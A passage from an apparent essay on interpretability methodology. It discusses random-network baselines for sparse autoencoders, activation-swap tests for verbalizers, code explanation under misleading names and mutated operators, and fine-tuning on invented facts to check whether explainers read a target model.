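Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the test to language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each model they tested from Pythia, a family of open models, in five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then gave Llama-3.1-70B texts that activated one of the resulting features and asked it to describe what the feature responds to.

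To score a description, they marked tokens in a set of texts. In some texts they marked the tokens that activated the feature, and in the others they marked tokens that didn't. Llama read the description and judged which texts had the right tokens marked. The score is an AUC, so 0.5 is chance.

Heap and colleagues did this for the trained models and for several random versions. In one, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and spread as the trained ones. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomised the rest. A third used Pythia's weights from before training. For a noise control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the input no longer identified the words in the text.

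On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random was wider on the smallest models. (An earlier study of transformers with a single layer had also found that the scores separated trained from random.)

The paper reports overall scores only in charts, but it also lists scores for randomly chosen features of the largest model. The table gives averages of these scores. Token entropy is close to 0 when a feature responds to a single token and higher when it responds to many.

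| Version | Score, layers 0–16 | Token entropy, layers 0 and 4 | Token entropy, layers 12 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Each score averages only ten features, and each entropy averages four, so the gap between 0.92 and 0.83 could be chance. The noise control clearly differs from both.

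One feature in layer 16 of the random network responded to the word "record". Llama explained that the word often refers to a document or an achievement, and this description scored 0.969. Another feature responded to "hand", and three of the five printed examples used the phrase "on the other hand". Llama described this feature as references to body parts or to objects held in the hand. The description gets the meaning wrong but still scored 0.917, presumably because anyone reading it will look for the word "hand". Llama seems to have added the meaning from its own knowledge of English.

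The noise control shows how the explainer behaves when there is no pattern to find. Llama described one feature as prepositions and articles that bind sentences together, and the description scored 0.532. Llama stated outright in only one of the 16 printed descriptions that no part of speech or grammatical function stood out, so the scores were needed to show that the descriptions were empty.

### Grounded in the input or in what the model learned

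A random network has learned nothing, but it still processes its input. Suppose z is a long list of numbers, mostly zeros, that records which features a piece of text has. The embeddings mix these into a shorter list, x = Dz, where D is a table of mixing weights. A random layer then multiplies x by its own weights W:

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The result is a mixture of the same z with different mixing weights, so an autoencoder may still be able to recover the features. Real layers do more than multiply, but in Heap and colleagues' simulations the structure also survived a small random network with a nonlinear step. Such a network may even make the structure easier to find. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving the structure or making it easier to find matters more in the random transformers.

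Llama's claim that a feature responds to "record" is therefore true of the random network. The claim is grounded in the input because it depends on which words went in. It doesn't depend on what training did to the weights, so it isn't grounded in learned computation and gives no reason to think that the network learned anything about records.

Token entropy helps to distinguish the trained model from the random versions. In the trained model, features in deeper layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens. One in layer 16 responded to numbers in street addresses, and its description scored 0.957. In the random versions, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, however deep the layer. The average score doesn't capture this difference and may even put the trained model at a disadvantage, since features that respond to many tokens can be harder to describe. Descriptions of the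 six printed features from the trained model's layers 20 to 28 averaged only 0.75.

Random networks don't always do so well. Heap and colleagues discuss an earlier study of transformers trained on chess games, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in the trained models than in random ones. They suggest that rare words in a text already line up with concepts, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, may not be as visible in the input.

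They conclude only that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders find something extra in trained models, not that autoencoders find nothing extra. I think the results support this narrower conclusion well.

In 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used activations from trained models but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of causal editing, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the trained ones. Training the autoencoder therefore added little that these measures could detect, though the activations may still contain learned information. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

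### Swapping activations and results

Random weights are probably a poor control for activation verbalizers. A verbalizer is trained on activations from working models, so it may write nonsense about a random model just because the activations are unlike those in its training data. A fairer test is to give it a working model's activations from a different input.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) reports such a test of Concept Lens, a method that ranks phrases by how well they match an activation. In one example, a model has to complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To reach the answer, "event horizon", the model should represent the concept of a black hole, which the sentence doesn't name. Concept Lens first has the model generate candidate phrases from the sentence and clues from the activation. It then runs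 the model on each phrase in a fixed prompt, derives a direction for the phrase from the resulting activations, and compares that direction with the activation under study.

Gong and colleagues paired sentences that require the same relation but different concepts. They pooled the phrases proposed for both sentences, kept the directions fixed, and changed only the activation. The table shows how often the correct concept ranked in the top ten.

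| Model | Pairs | Own activation | Partner's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 204 | 71.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 131 | 88.2% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 124 | 65.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 98 | 73.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 204 | 61.0% | 4.2% |

Each pool held at most 50 phrases, so a random ranking would put the correct one in the top ten at least 20% of the time. The figures for the partner's activation are well below that, so the ranking clearly depends on the activation, and the partner's activation seems to have pushed other phrases above the correct one.

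The test has some limits. Gong and colleagues kept only pairs for which the model had already proposed both correct concepts, at most 204 of 1,200, and chose layers where the signal was clear. Even with the right activation, the correct concept ranked first only 5–13% of the time. They also report that a sentence's own concept outscored its partner's in 93–99% of direct comparisons, but in only 1–7% after the activations were swapped within each pair. The figure after the swap adds no information, because the swap reverses each comparison.

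A more serious problem is text inversion. Concept Lens might match "black hole" to traces of "gravity" and "light", even if the model never represented a black hole. Gong and colleagues also ranked phrases by the probability the model gave them as continuations of the text. This put the correct concept in the top ten in 71–88% of cases, compared with 85–98% for Concept Lens, which had the advantage of being scored at its best layer. Much of the answer was therefore available from the text.

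Editing the activation gives better evidence that the model uses the concept. Gong and colleagues kept the sentence the same and added the partner concept's direction to the model's activations. The partner's answer then appeared among the model's ten most likely next tokens in 20–58% of trials, compared with 2–5% when they added random directions of the same size.

An evaluator can apply the same idea to an agent that studies circuits by swapping results between components. For example, Claude could recite from memory that head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small copies a name. The evaluator can give Claude that head's label with the results for a head that attends to the previous token. If Claude describes name copying, it is relying on the label, and if it describes attention to the previous token, it is relying on the results. Adding noise to the results would weaken the evidence, whereas swapping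 them gives Claude clear evidence for a different answer.

### Matching the control to the claim

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because they didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The paper argues that such corrections aren't enough for neural networks. A simple classifier can use the activations of a random network to sort film reviews into positive and negative more accurately than chance, so results from a trained network have to be better than those from a random one, not just better than chance.

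The paper also warns against measuring one thing and claiming another, for instance by showing that a concept can be read from the activations and concluding that the network computes it. The right control removes what the claim is about and keeps everything else:

| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| The description is about this input | Activations from another input |
| The network learned this feature | The same architecture with random weights |
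| The network learned more than the meanings of single words | Random weights, but with the trained embeddings |
| This block of layers produces the feature | Random weights in that block only |
| The network learned this from the labels | A copy trained on shuffled labels |
| Fine-tuning added this knowledge | The model from before fine-tuning |
| This component has this role | Results from another component under the same label |
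| Training the autoencoder revealed this feature | A partly random autoencoder on the same activations |

An untrained model can differ from a trained one in the size of its weights as well as in what it has learned. Heap and colleagues found that random weights with the same mean and spread as Pythia's trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than Pythia's weights from before training did. They suspect the size of the weights explains this. An evaluator who used only the untrained weights might mistake an effect of weight size for an effect of learning.

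One random network may also be unusual, so it's better to use several. If the trained network scores higher than all of B random ones, the smallest possible p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if training made no difference) is

p = 1 ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Some controls, such as shuffling labels for a simple classifier, take very little computation to repeat. But Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one GPU for each version of the largest Pythia model, so 20 random versions would take about 1,400 GPU-hours. A low p-value would show only that training affected the score, so the evaluator should also report the size of the difference.

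## Editing programs so that names and behaviour disagree

An evaluator can change one name or operator in a program, leave the rest of the file as it was, and run the program to see exactly what the change did. This is a much smaller change than replacing a network's weights with random numbers, which removes everything the network learned. The edited program is a counterfactual artifact, one altered so that reading it and guessing from prior knowledge lead to different answers.

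Renaming identifiers, as with randomNum's parameters, should leave an explanation unchanged if it is grounded in the code. Changing an operator or a constant while keeping the names alters the behaviour, so a grounded explanation should change too.

### One function in six versions

Take a short Python function:

```
def sort_ascending(items):
    for i in range(len(items)):
        for j in range(len(items) - 1):
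            if items[j] > items[j + 1]:
                items[j], items[j + 1] = items[j + 1], items[j]
    return items
```

The program uses bubble sort, which goes through the list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Given [2, 3, 1], it returns [1, 2, 3]. Changing `>` to `<` reverses the result to [3, 2, 1]. Combining the two comparisons with three names gives six versions. The table gives the answer an explainer would reach if it relied only on the code, only on the name, or only on its memory of bubble sort, which most textbooks present in ascending order.

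| Name | Comparison | From the code | From the name | From memory of bubble sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sort_ascending | > | ascending | ascending | ascending |
| sort_descending | > | ascending | descending | ascending |
| f | > | ascending | no hint | ascending |
| sort_ascending | < | descending | ascending | ascending |
| sort_descending | < | descending | descending | ascending |
| f | < | descending | no hint | ascending |

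The original function can't serve as a test, because an explainer would answer "ascending" whether it read the code, followed the name or remembered how a bubble sort usually works. Renaming the function `sort_descending` catches an explainer that follows the name, but one that merely recognises a bubble sort would still pass. Keeping the original name and reversing the comparison catches both, but doesn't show whether the explainer relied on the name or on memory. To find that out, the evaluator also needs a version with the name `f` and the reversed comparison (`<`), where only memory suggests "ascending".

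An explainer that always answers "descending" would be right about the reversed function, so it should earn credit only if it is also right about the unreversed one. The best explanation of a misnamed function is something like "despite its name, this sorts from largest to smallest". The remark about the name would change if the function were renamed, so the evaluator should score only the claim about the behaviour.

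### Checking that an edit did what it should

Renaming by search-and-replace can break a program, because the program may look up a function by the text of its name while it runs, or other files may call it. In their renaming framework, Face/Off, Shen and colleagues rename only things defined inside the snippet and exclude cases where a name can affect how the program runs. They then parse both versions and check that the structure is identical apart from the names. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, also check behaviour by running each altered program against the original's tests and discarding it if the results differ.

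An edit meant to change a program's behaviour needs at least one input on which the two versions give different outputs. Some edits fail this check. For example, changing `>` to `>=` in sort_ascending makes the function swap equal neighbours too, but a list of whole numbers still comes out the same. Software testers call such an edited program an equivalent mutant. A correct explanation of the output shouldn't change after this edit, so an evaluator who treated an unchanged explanation as a missed edit would penalise a right answer.

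Running the code is safer than asking a language model whether an edit matters. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) sorts models' mistakes on this question. In 33 cases, the edit replaced one comparison with another that overlaps it, as `>` and `>=` do. Another 37 mostly involved C's `++` and `--` operators, which change a variable as a side effect, and 32 required the model to track a condition set earlier in the code. Only 4 involved a reversed comparison. These are counts rather than rates, so reversed comparisons may have been rare among the edits. Still, the one in sort_ascending could be one of the easier edits to notice, and a test should include subtler ones.

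An altered program can also be harder to explain for reasons unrelated to grounding. In one control, Shen and colleagues inserted code that does nothing, without renaming anything. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy at matching programs with descriptions fell from 78% to 64%, while three other models lost less than a percentage point. If the inserted code had come with misleading names, an evaluator might have attributed the whole drop to the names. A program with misleading names therefore needs a control that is equally odd but doesn't mislead, such as the same program with neutral names.

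### Experts and unconventional programs

The method is older than language models. In 1984 Soloway and Ehrlich tested their account of expert knowledge by giving novices and experts programs that either followed or broke the usual conventions. The unconventional programs disrupted the experts' comprehension, which would be unlikely if experts were only better at tracing code line by line.

The result means that the experts relied partly on their expectations when reading ordinary programs, not that they had stopped reading the code. Ordinary programs alone would never have revealed this reliance.

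*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this test for language models, which swapped the names of Python's built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, for example, calling `print` on a list returns its length. The models tested, now several generations old, failed to write correct code under such swaps, and some became more confident in their wrong predictions as model size increased.

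### Four sets of names

Face/Off gives the same program four sets of names:

- **Original**: the names the programmers chose.
- **Perturbative**: similar words, which a small model called CodeBERT helps to select.
- **Anonymous**: placeholders such as func0 and var1.
- **Confusing**: names from a randomly chosen donor program, assigned by type and order of appearance.

The first task was to decide whether a short description matches a program. Shen and colleagues paired each of 600 samples once with its own description and once with a random wrong one, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

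| Model | Original | Perturbative | Anonymous | Confusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3% | 71.5% | 67.6% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.0% | 91.8% | 87.6% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5% | 86.6% | 85.3% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3% | 84.7% | 79.7% | 67.9% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives GPT-3.5-turbo 71.5% with anonymous names, which is the perturbative figure here, so two entries may have changed places.)

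All four models date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind the models programmers use in late 2026, so the figures are better evidence about how to run such a test than about what current models do.

Most of the errors were rejections of the correct description. With confusing names, GPT-4o-mini accepted the correct description only 39% of the time, down from 77%, but it still rejected 97% of the wrong ones. Llama 3 also became more likely to accept wrong descriptions, rejecting all of them for the original programs but only 82% when the names were confusing.

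The second task was to summarise the program in one sentence. Shen and colleagues scored each summary with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording reappears in the same order. Every model scored lower with each kind of altered name than with the original names, and lowest with confusing names. GPT-4o-mini scored 17.8 with original names, 14.4 with anonymous names and 13.7 with confusing names.

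These ROUGE-L scores are hard to interpret, because a correct summary gets little credit if its wording differs from the reference summary. In a side experiment, Shen and colleagues put all the tokens of each program in random order, which destroys the program. GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries still scored 15.0, compared with 14.97 when the code was intact but the names were anonymous. A summary can apparently get most of its score by mentioning the right topic, so a drop in ROUGE-L is weak evidence about whether the model followed the code.

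The anonymous condition still contained some cues in both tasks. Calls to functions defined elsewhere kept their names, since changing them could break the program. When Shen and colleagues moved these names away from where the code used them, accuracy fell further. GPT-4o-mini scored 75.5%, compared with 79.3% on anonymous code with a similar amount of padding.

### Which way the answers move

A model may score lower with misleading names because it follows the names, or because the strange combination of names and code confuses it. To tell these apart, Shen and colleagues checked whether the model's wrong answers moved towards the known donor program that each misleading name came from.

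They showed the models each program with two descriptions, its own and the donor's, and asked which one fitted.

| Model | Original | Anonymous | Confusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

Removing the informative names made almost no difference for three of the models, so the rest of the program was enough for them to choose a description. Adding the donor's names then led GPT-4o-mini to pick the donor's description for nearly a quarter of the programs.

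The anonymous condition makes this much more convincing than the drop alone. It doesn't fully rule out confusion, because a model guessing between two descriptions will also pick the donor's half the time. Adding a third description, of an unrelated program, would help, because a confused model would split its errors between the two wrong descriptions, while a model that follows the names would mostly choose the donor's.

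The summaries provide something close to that comparison. Shen and colleagues measured how similar each summary of a confusingly named program was to the donor's description, to the correct description, and to that of an unrelated program. The similarity to the donor was above the unrelated level and below the similarity to the correct description. On average, then, the names pulled the summaries part of the way. (Shen and colleagues chose donors at random without checking that they did something different, so some may have resembled the program by accident.)

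In one example, the models had to finish a function that computes the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of some numbers from their mean. With its confusing names, the function began like this:

```
def even_odd_count(num: list[float]) -> float:
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

The second line computes an average, despite the variable's name. GPT-3.5-turbo completed the function by counting the even and odd numbers and returning the difference. It had solved the same problem correctly with the original names and with placeholders. Shen and colleagues selected this single case, but the content of the error leaves little doubt that the misleading naming caused it.

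Function names seem to have the most influence. Shen and colleagues changed one name in each program. Summary quality fell most when they changed the function's name, even though it appeared only 1.1 times on average, compared with 3.3 times for a parameter's name.

### Where names matter little

Knowing a program's purpose helps with matching and summarising, and names are a legitimate source of that knowledge. Shen and colleagues therefore added a control task, which was to identify the type of one variable, such as a list, a number or a piece of text. The answer was available in the nearby code. If a program sets a variable to an empty list and then appends to it, the variable is a list even if its name is count.

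They selected 317 such variables from 217 projects and gave each its original name, a placeholder, or the name of a real variable of a different type.

| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Placeholder | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only one difference remained significant. GPT-4o-mini was more accurate with misleading names than with placeholders, whereas a model that relies on names should be less accurate with misleading ones.

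Shen and colleagues conclude that names matter less when nearby code determines the answer. That is plausible, but the control also used a much weaker edit, changing only one name, whereas the main experiments changed every eligible name. Giving all the variables misleading names and then asking for one type would show how much of the contrast comes from the task.

### Purpose, output and odd-looking names

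In the experiment that compared models with 50 students, Le and colleagues asked for a function's output on a given input, which the code determines completely. They tested seven small models on 20 functions. The best of them, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was right 64% of the time with the original names, 64% with meaningless ones and 52% with misleading ones. SmolLM3-3B scored 45%, 44% and 34%. The other five scored below 25% in every condition, so their scores had little room to fall. No model reproduced the improvement that the most experienced students showed with misleading names.

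As with the choice between two descriptions, the two better models did almost as well with meaningless names as with the original ones, but considerably worse with misleading names. Low confidence was not a reliable sign of these errors. On a larger set of 50 tasks, the models' confidence in their wrong answers was lower with misleading names than with meaningless ones in 26 tasks and higher in 24.

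Results for larger models are less clear-cut. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which are newer than the Face/Off models but also outdated now. When GPT-4o summarised a Minesweeper program, it recognised the game and described how to win, but with the names removed it described updates to a grid line by line. Over a set of such programs, the score for its summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, with GPT-4o itself as the judge.

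That drop shouldn't count as a lack of grounding. Every statement in a line-by-line description may be true, and the code without its names may not show that the marked squares are mines. The names gave real information about the program's purpose, and the judge compared each summary with a reference that stated that purpose. On programming-contest solutions, where names are mostly one or two letters and the algorithm reveals the purpose, the change ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 0.7.

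For output prediction on the contest programs, *When Names Disappear* reports these success rates:

| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alike strings | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 75.5% |

The look-alike strings are names made of characters that are hard to tell apart. They hurt every model more than misleading names did, although they have no false meaning to follow. Presumably the models mixed the variables up. Anyone who tested only look-alike strings might conclude that the models had been relying on meaningful names, when much of the loss came from names that are simply hard to read. (On the larger programs, the order varied from model to model.)

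Names can also trigger recall. *When Names Disappear* includes an experiment with new inputs for the same programs, chosen so that the correct output differed from the published one. GPT-4o still gave the published output in 13 contest cases with the original names, 5 with look-alike strings and 2 with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. These numbers are small, but it is hard to explain except by memory why a model would give the published output for a new input.

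A correct output doesn't show how the model reached it. Rong and colleagues gave a model a Java function named binomialCoefficient, which counts the ways to choose k things from n. For n = 3 and k = 2, the model explained the loop in general terms and then took the answer, 3, from the mathematical formula. When they scrambled the names, added useless code and altered the control flow, the model followed each step of the loop and again reached 3. If the loop had contained an error, only following its steps would have been likely to reveal it.

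### Changing the behaviour under the old names

In all these experiments the program's behaviour stayed the same. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, changed the behaviour instead. They asked a model to explain a program in plain English, made a small edit, and asked it to explain the edited program in a fresh session. The model passed if a person comparing the two explanations could identify the edit.

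In one program, a function called get_min returns the first element of a heap, a structure that keeps its smallest element in front. The edit made it return the last element:

```
return self.heap[0]     # original
return self.heap[-1]    # edited
```

GPT-4 explained both versions as returning the smallest element.

The first test used 324 edits to 12 programs that GPT-4 had largely written. GPT-4 passed on 76.5% of the edits to single functions. Its pass rate was 33.3% in programs with one class (a bundle of data and the functions that work on it), 28.4% in programs with several classes, and 17.3% in programs that also run several tasks at once. Pass rates did not clearly differ between edits early and late in the program.

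A failure can mean that both explanations were true but too general to mention the edited detail, or that the second explanation described code that was no longer there. For example, Khatib and colleagues deleted the line `j += 1` from a merge sort, and GPT-4 still wrote that the index goes up. They also changed a calculation from size divided by capacity to size times capacity, and GPT-4 still described a division. Only this second kind of failure shows that the explanation came from somewhere other than the code. A vague explanation needs a follow-up question about the edited part.

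Cues other than names also misled the models. One edited function printed the contents of customers' shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet: " in its output, and GPT-4 reported that it printed wallet balances. *CodeCrash* (2025) deliberately adds misleading text to programs. One of its examples contains print statements with messages that certain variables have no effect. Qwen2.5-72B worked through the code correctly but then changed its final answer because of the messages.

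The second test used 150 edits to 50 short programs written by people. GPT-4 passed for 49.3% of them, and OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.2 for 85.3%:

| Type of edit | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing, repeating or moving a statement | 46% | 76% |
| Changing an operator | 44% | 88% |
| Changing a value | 58% | 92% |

In more than 48% of the cases it passed, GPT-5.2 explicitly called the edited code wrong, with words such as "bug" or "should be". Khatib and colleagues suspect that it may succeed by noticing departures from standard patterns, without reasoning deeply about the code. Such an explanation is still grounded by the definition used here, because it changes when the code does. Memory of standard patterns helps the model by making the odd line stand out. But this approach can miss an edit that turns one standard pattern into another, such as ascending order into descending, because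 nothing looks unusual except the mismatch with the name.

The results also don't include how often GPT-5.2 reports bugs in the unedited programs. If it tended to report bugs whether or not a program had been edited, some of its passes would be luck.

Comparing explanations by hand is slow. Ashok, Thomason and May (2026), in *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs*, automate the comparison by having a second model write a program from the explanation alone, then checking whether that program gives the same outputs as the original on test inputs. The second model also makes mistakes. Even when it was given correct descriptions, its programs matched the original's outputs only 73% of the time. Khatib and colleagues rejected this approach because that noise could hide the effect of a one-character edit. The approach also requires test inputs for which the edited and unedited versions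 give different outputs. For example, sort_ascending returns the same result for [1, 1, 1] whichever way its comparison points.

### The strongest models

GPT-5.2 is about a year old, and few results exist for the strongest models of 2026. The two-description test provides the best evidence that names influence models, but its published results only cover models up to GPT-4o-mini.

Strong models can read short pieces of code. In *FM-Agent* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code correctly predicted the result of running a function in 438 of 444 cases. The functions presumably had ordinary names, so this doesn't show what the model would do if a name and the code disagreed. In a small case study, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 corrected wrong names in every test with readable code. When it reconstructed deliberately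 scrambled code, it often kept the wrong names next to comments that described the operation correctly.

Even a model that can read code well may therefore not do so habitually. GPT-5.2 did very well on single-function programs, but these are the easiest setting. GPT-4's results fell steeply as programs grew, and nobody has repeated that part of the experiment with GPT-5.2.

### Whether it is a mistake to trust a name

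Names usually match a program's behaviour, so a model that uses them will usually be right, and it would be strange to call this a defect. Shen and colleagues agree that models shouldn't ignore names, and ask whether models give them the right weight when the code contradicts them.

The right weight depends on how well the explainer reads. Suppose a share r of functions called sort_ascending really do sort in ascending order, and an explainer misreads the comparison with probability e. It reads the code as descending. If its misreadings have nothing to do with whether the name is true, the odds that the function sorts in ascending order after all are

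odds = (r × e) ÷ ((1 − r) × (1 − e))

Suppose a name is accurate with probability r = 0.99 and a reader misreads code with probability e = 0.05. When the name and the reading disagree, the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of the name, so the reader should trust the name. With e = 0.001, the odds are about 10 to 1 against it. The odds are even when e = 1 − r, so the reader should trust the name as long as it misreads code more often than programmers misname it.

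This fits the control task on types, where the evidence was clear and misleading names did little harm. Some of the errors in the two-description test may even be excusable, because GPT-4o-mini chose correctly from the code about 99% of the time when the names were neutral, and surely fewer than one in a hundred ordinary programs have names that all belong to a different program.

The defence depends on r, however, and r is lower for the programs that auditors worry about, such as tampered or decompiled ones. A model that applies the odds of ordinary code to these programs will be wrong about the ones whose explanations matter most. An explainer can also lower its misreading rate by tracing [2, 3, 1] through the loop, or by running the function if it has the tools, and the name should then have little effect on its conclusion.

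Models do somewhat better when the prompt indicates that names may not match behaviour. Shen and colleagues either added examples with altered names to the prompt, or told the models that names might have been changed and asked them to replace the names with placeholders before summarising. Several scores on programs with confusing names improved, but none reached the scores achieved with the original names. An evaluator should run the test with and without such a warning, since most users won't give one.

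Training can further reduce a model's reliance on names, but it can also lower performance on ordinary programs. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT to summarise programs with anonymous names, its score rose from 9.8 to 13.8 on programs with confusing names and fell from 19.5 to 18.5 on ordinary ones.

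## Explaining models that have been taught invented facts

Fine-tuning a language model, like changing an operator in a program, can make guessing give the wrong answer. The evaluator invents a fact, trains the target model on texts that state it, checks that the target can repeat it, and then asks the explainer about it. An explainer that has never seen those texts can only get the fact from the target or by a lucky guess.

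Activation verbalizers need this test more than other explainers do, because they often share nearly all of their target's knowledge.

### Two ways to put activations into words

Li and colleagues tested two verbalizers. One, Patchscopes, needs no training. The user runs the target on a text such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and saves the activation at the last token. The user then gives the verbalizer an unfinished phrase, such as "The country of origin for x", replaces its activation at x with the saved one, and lets it continue the phrase. It's hard to know in advance which of the verbalizer's layers should receive the activation, so Li and colleagues tried them all. This produces 32 continuations with Llama 3.1 8B, and they counted a question as correctly answered if any of them contained the answer.

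The other method, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), trains the verbalizer on LatentQA, a set of questions about a model's activations during conversations in which the model has been given instructions, such as to act like a pirate. The trained verbalizer receives one layer's activations for every token of a text and gives a single answer to each question. Activation oracles are a later development of this method.

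In the main experiments the target and the verbalizer both came from the same model family, either Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 8B.

### Scores that needed no activations

Li and colleagues began with six sets of questions that earlier work had used to evaluate verbalizers. The questions cover a country's currency, a dish's country of origin, an athlete's sport, an athlete's position, the company behind a product, and a star's constellation. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the verbalizer's model the target's input text and the question, but no activations. The table gives average accuracy over the six sets.

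| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

(The Patchscopes figures are unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the same Llama test in a different order on their hardware, the average rose to 0.49.)

LIT was not given the input text, so it had to get the topic, such as paella, from the activations. But the baseline shows that a model given the topic can name the country without further information from the target, so a correct answer is not evidence that the target contains that fact.

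To test whether activations contain enough of the input text to answer the questions, Li and colleagues trained another model to rebuild the text from them. Given the activations for all tokens, it rebuilt the text almost word for word. Given only the last token's activation, it kept the structure but lost details. For example, it replaced Pizza Hut Park with the Emirates Stadium in a phrase about a team moving there in 2005. They then gave the rebuilt texts to an ordinary Llama and asked it the same questions. With the texts rebuilt from all tokens, Llama's average over the six sets was again 0.64. It did better than LIT on dishes (0.59 against 0.45) and worse on athletes' sports (0.76 against 0.84).

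This shows that text inversion could produce LIT's scores, though it doesn't prove that LIT works that way. To find out whether it does, the evaluator needs questions whose answers the target knows and the verbalizer doesn't.

### People who do not exist

Li and colleagues built PersonaQA for this purpose. It describes 72 made-up people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. There are three versions:

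| Version | Person | Country the target learns | Guess from the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | Mohammad Aziz | Pakistan | Pakistan |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz | France | Pakistan |
| Invented | Gravos Brixuna | Veloria | none |

The shuffled version reassigns the same attributes to different people, so a person's name no longer indicates the right answer. The invented version replaces everything with made-up details, including a sport called Zephyrball. For each version, Li and colleagues had language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person, about 36,000 texts in all, and fine-tuned a target model on them. They then ran the target on "My name is" followed by a person's name and asked the verbalizer about each attribute.

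The table shows how often LIT gave the attribute that the Llama target had learned.

| Attribute | Stereotyped | Shuffled | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 72% | 3% | 0% |
| Food | 19% | 3% | 0% |
| Drink | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Music genre | 33% | 6% | 0% |
| Sport | 29% | 8% | 0% |
| Board game | 42% | 1% | 0% |

LIT named the country 72% of the time and the text-only baseline 36%, an uplift of 36 points. Without the shuffled version, that would have looked like a success. On Ministral, LIT scored 100% and the baseline 3%, an uplift of 97 points, but LIT's score fell to 1% when the attributes were shuffled.

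The baseline had done badly because the ordinary chat model often refused to answer or didn't reach the answer within the first 20 tokens, where Li and colleagues looked for it. LIT had learned in training to answer briefly, so the uplift measured a difference in answering style. An evaluator can avoid this by training the blind model to answer in the same format, but testing with shuffled facts revealed the problem even without such a model.

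Li and colleagues also checked the results in the other direction, by scoring each target's answers against the list of facts that it had not learned. For the country question with LIT on Llama, this gives four figures:

| Facts the target learned | LIT names the stereotyped country | LIT names the shuffled country |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 72% | 3% |
| Shuffled | 94% | 3% |

If LIT were reading the target's knowledge, the high figure should move to the right-hand column in the bottom row. It stays on the left. LIT named Pakistan whether the target had learned Pakistan or France, so the country came from the name and from LIT's own associations with it. (It's unclear why 94% is higher than 72%, but the difference runs the wrong way for a verbalizer that reads what its target learned.)

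Patchscopes at first seems to do better. With the shuffled facts it named the right sport for 24% of people and the right board game for 27%. But it had 32 attempts at each question. If each attempt independently has a probability p of containing the right answer by luck, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)³²

which is already about 28% when p is only 1%. Li and colleagues tested this by asking an ordinary Llama each question 32 times without activations and scoring it by the same rule. It got 19% for both sports and board games, and its scores on the other attributes followed the same pattern as those of Patchscopes.

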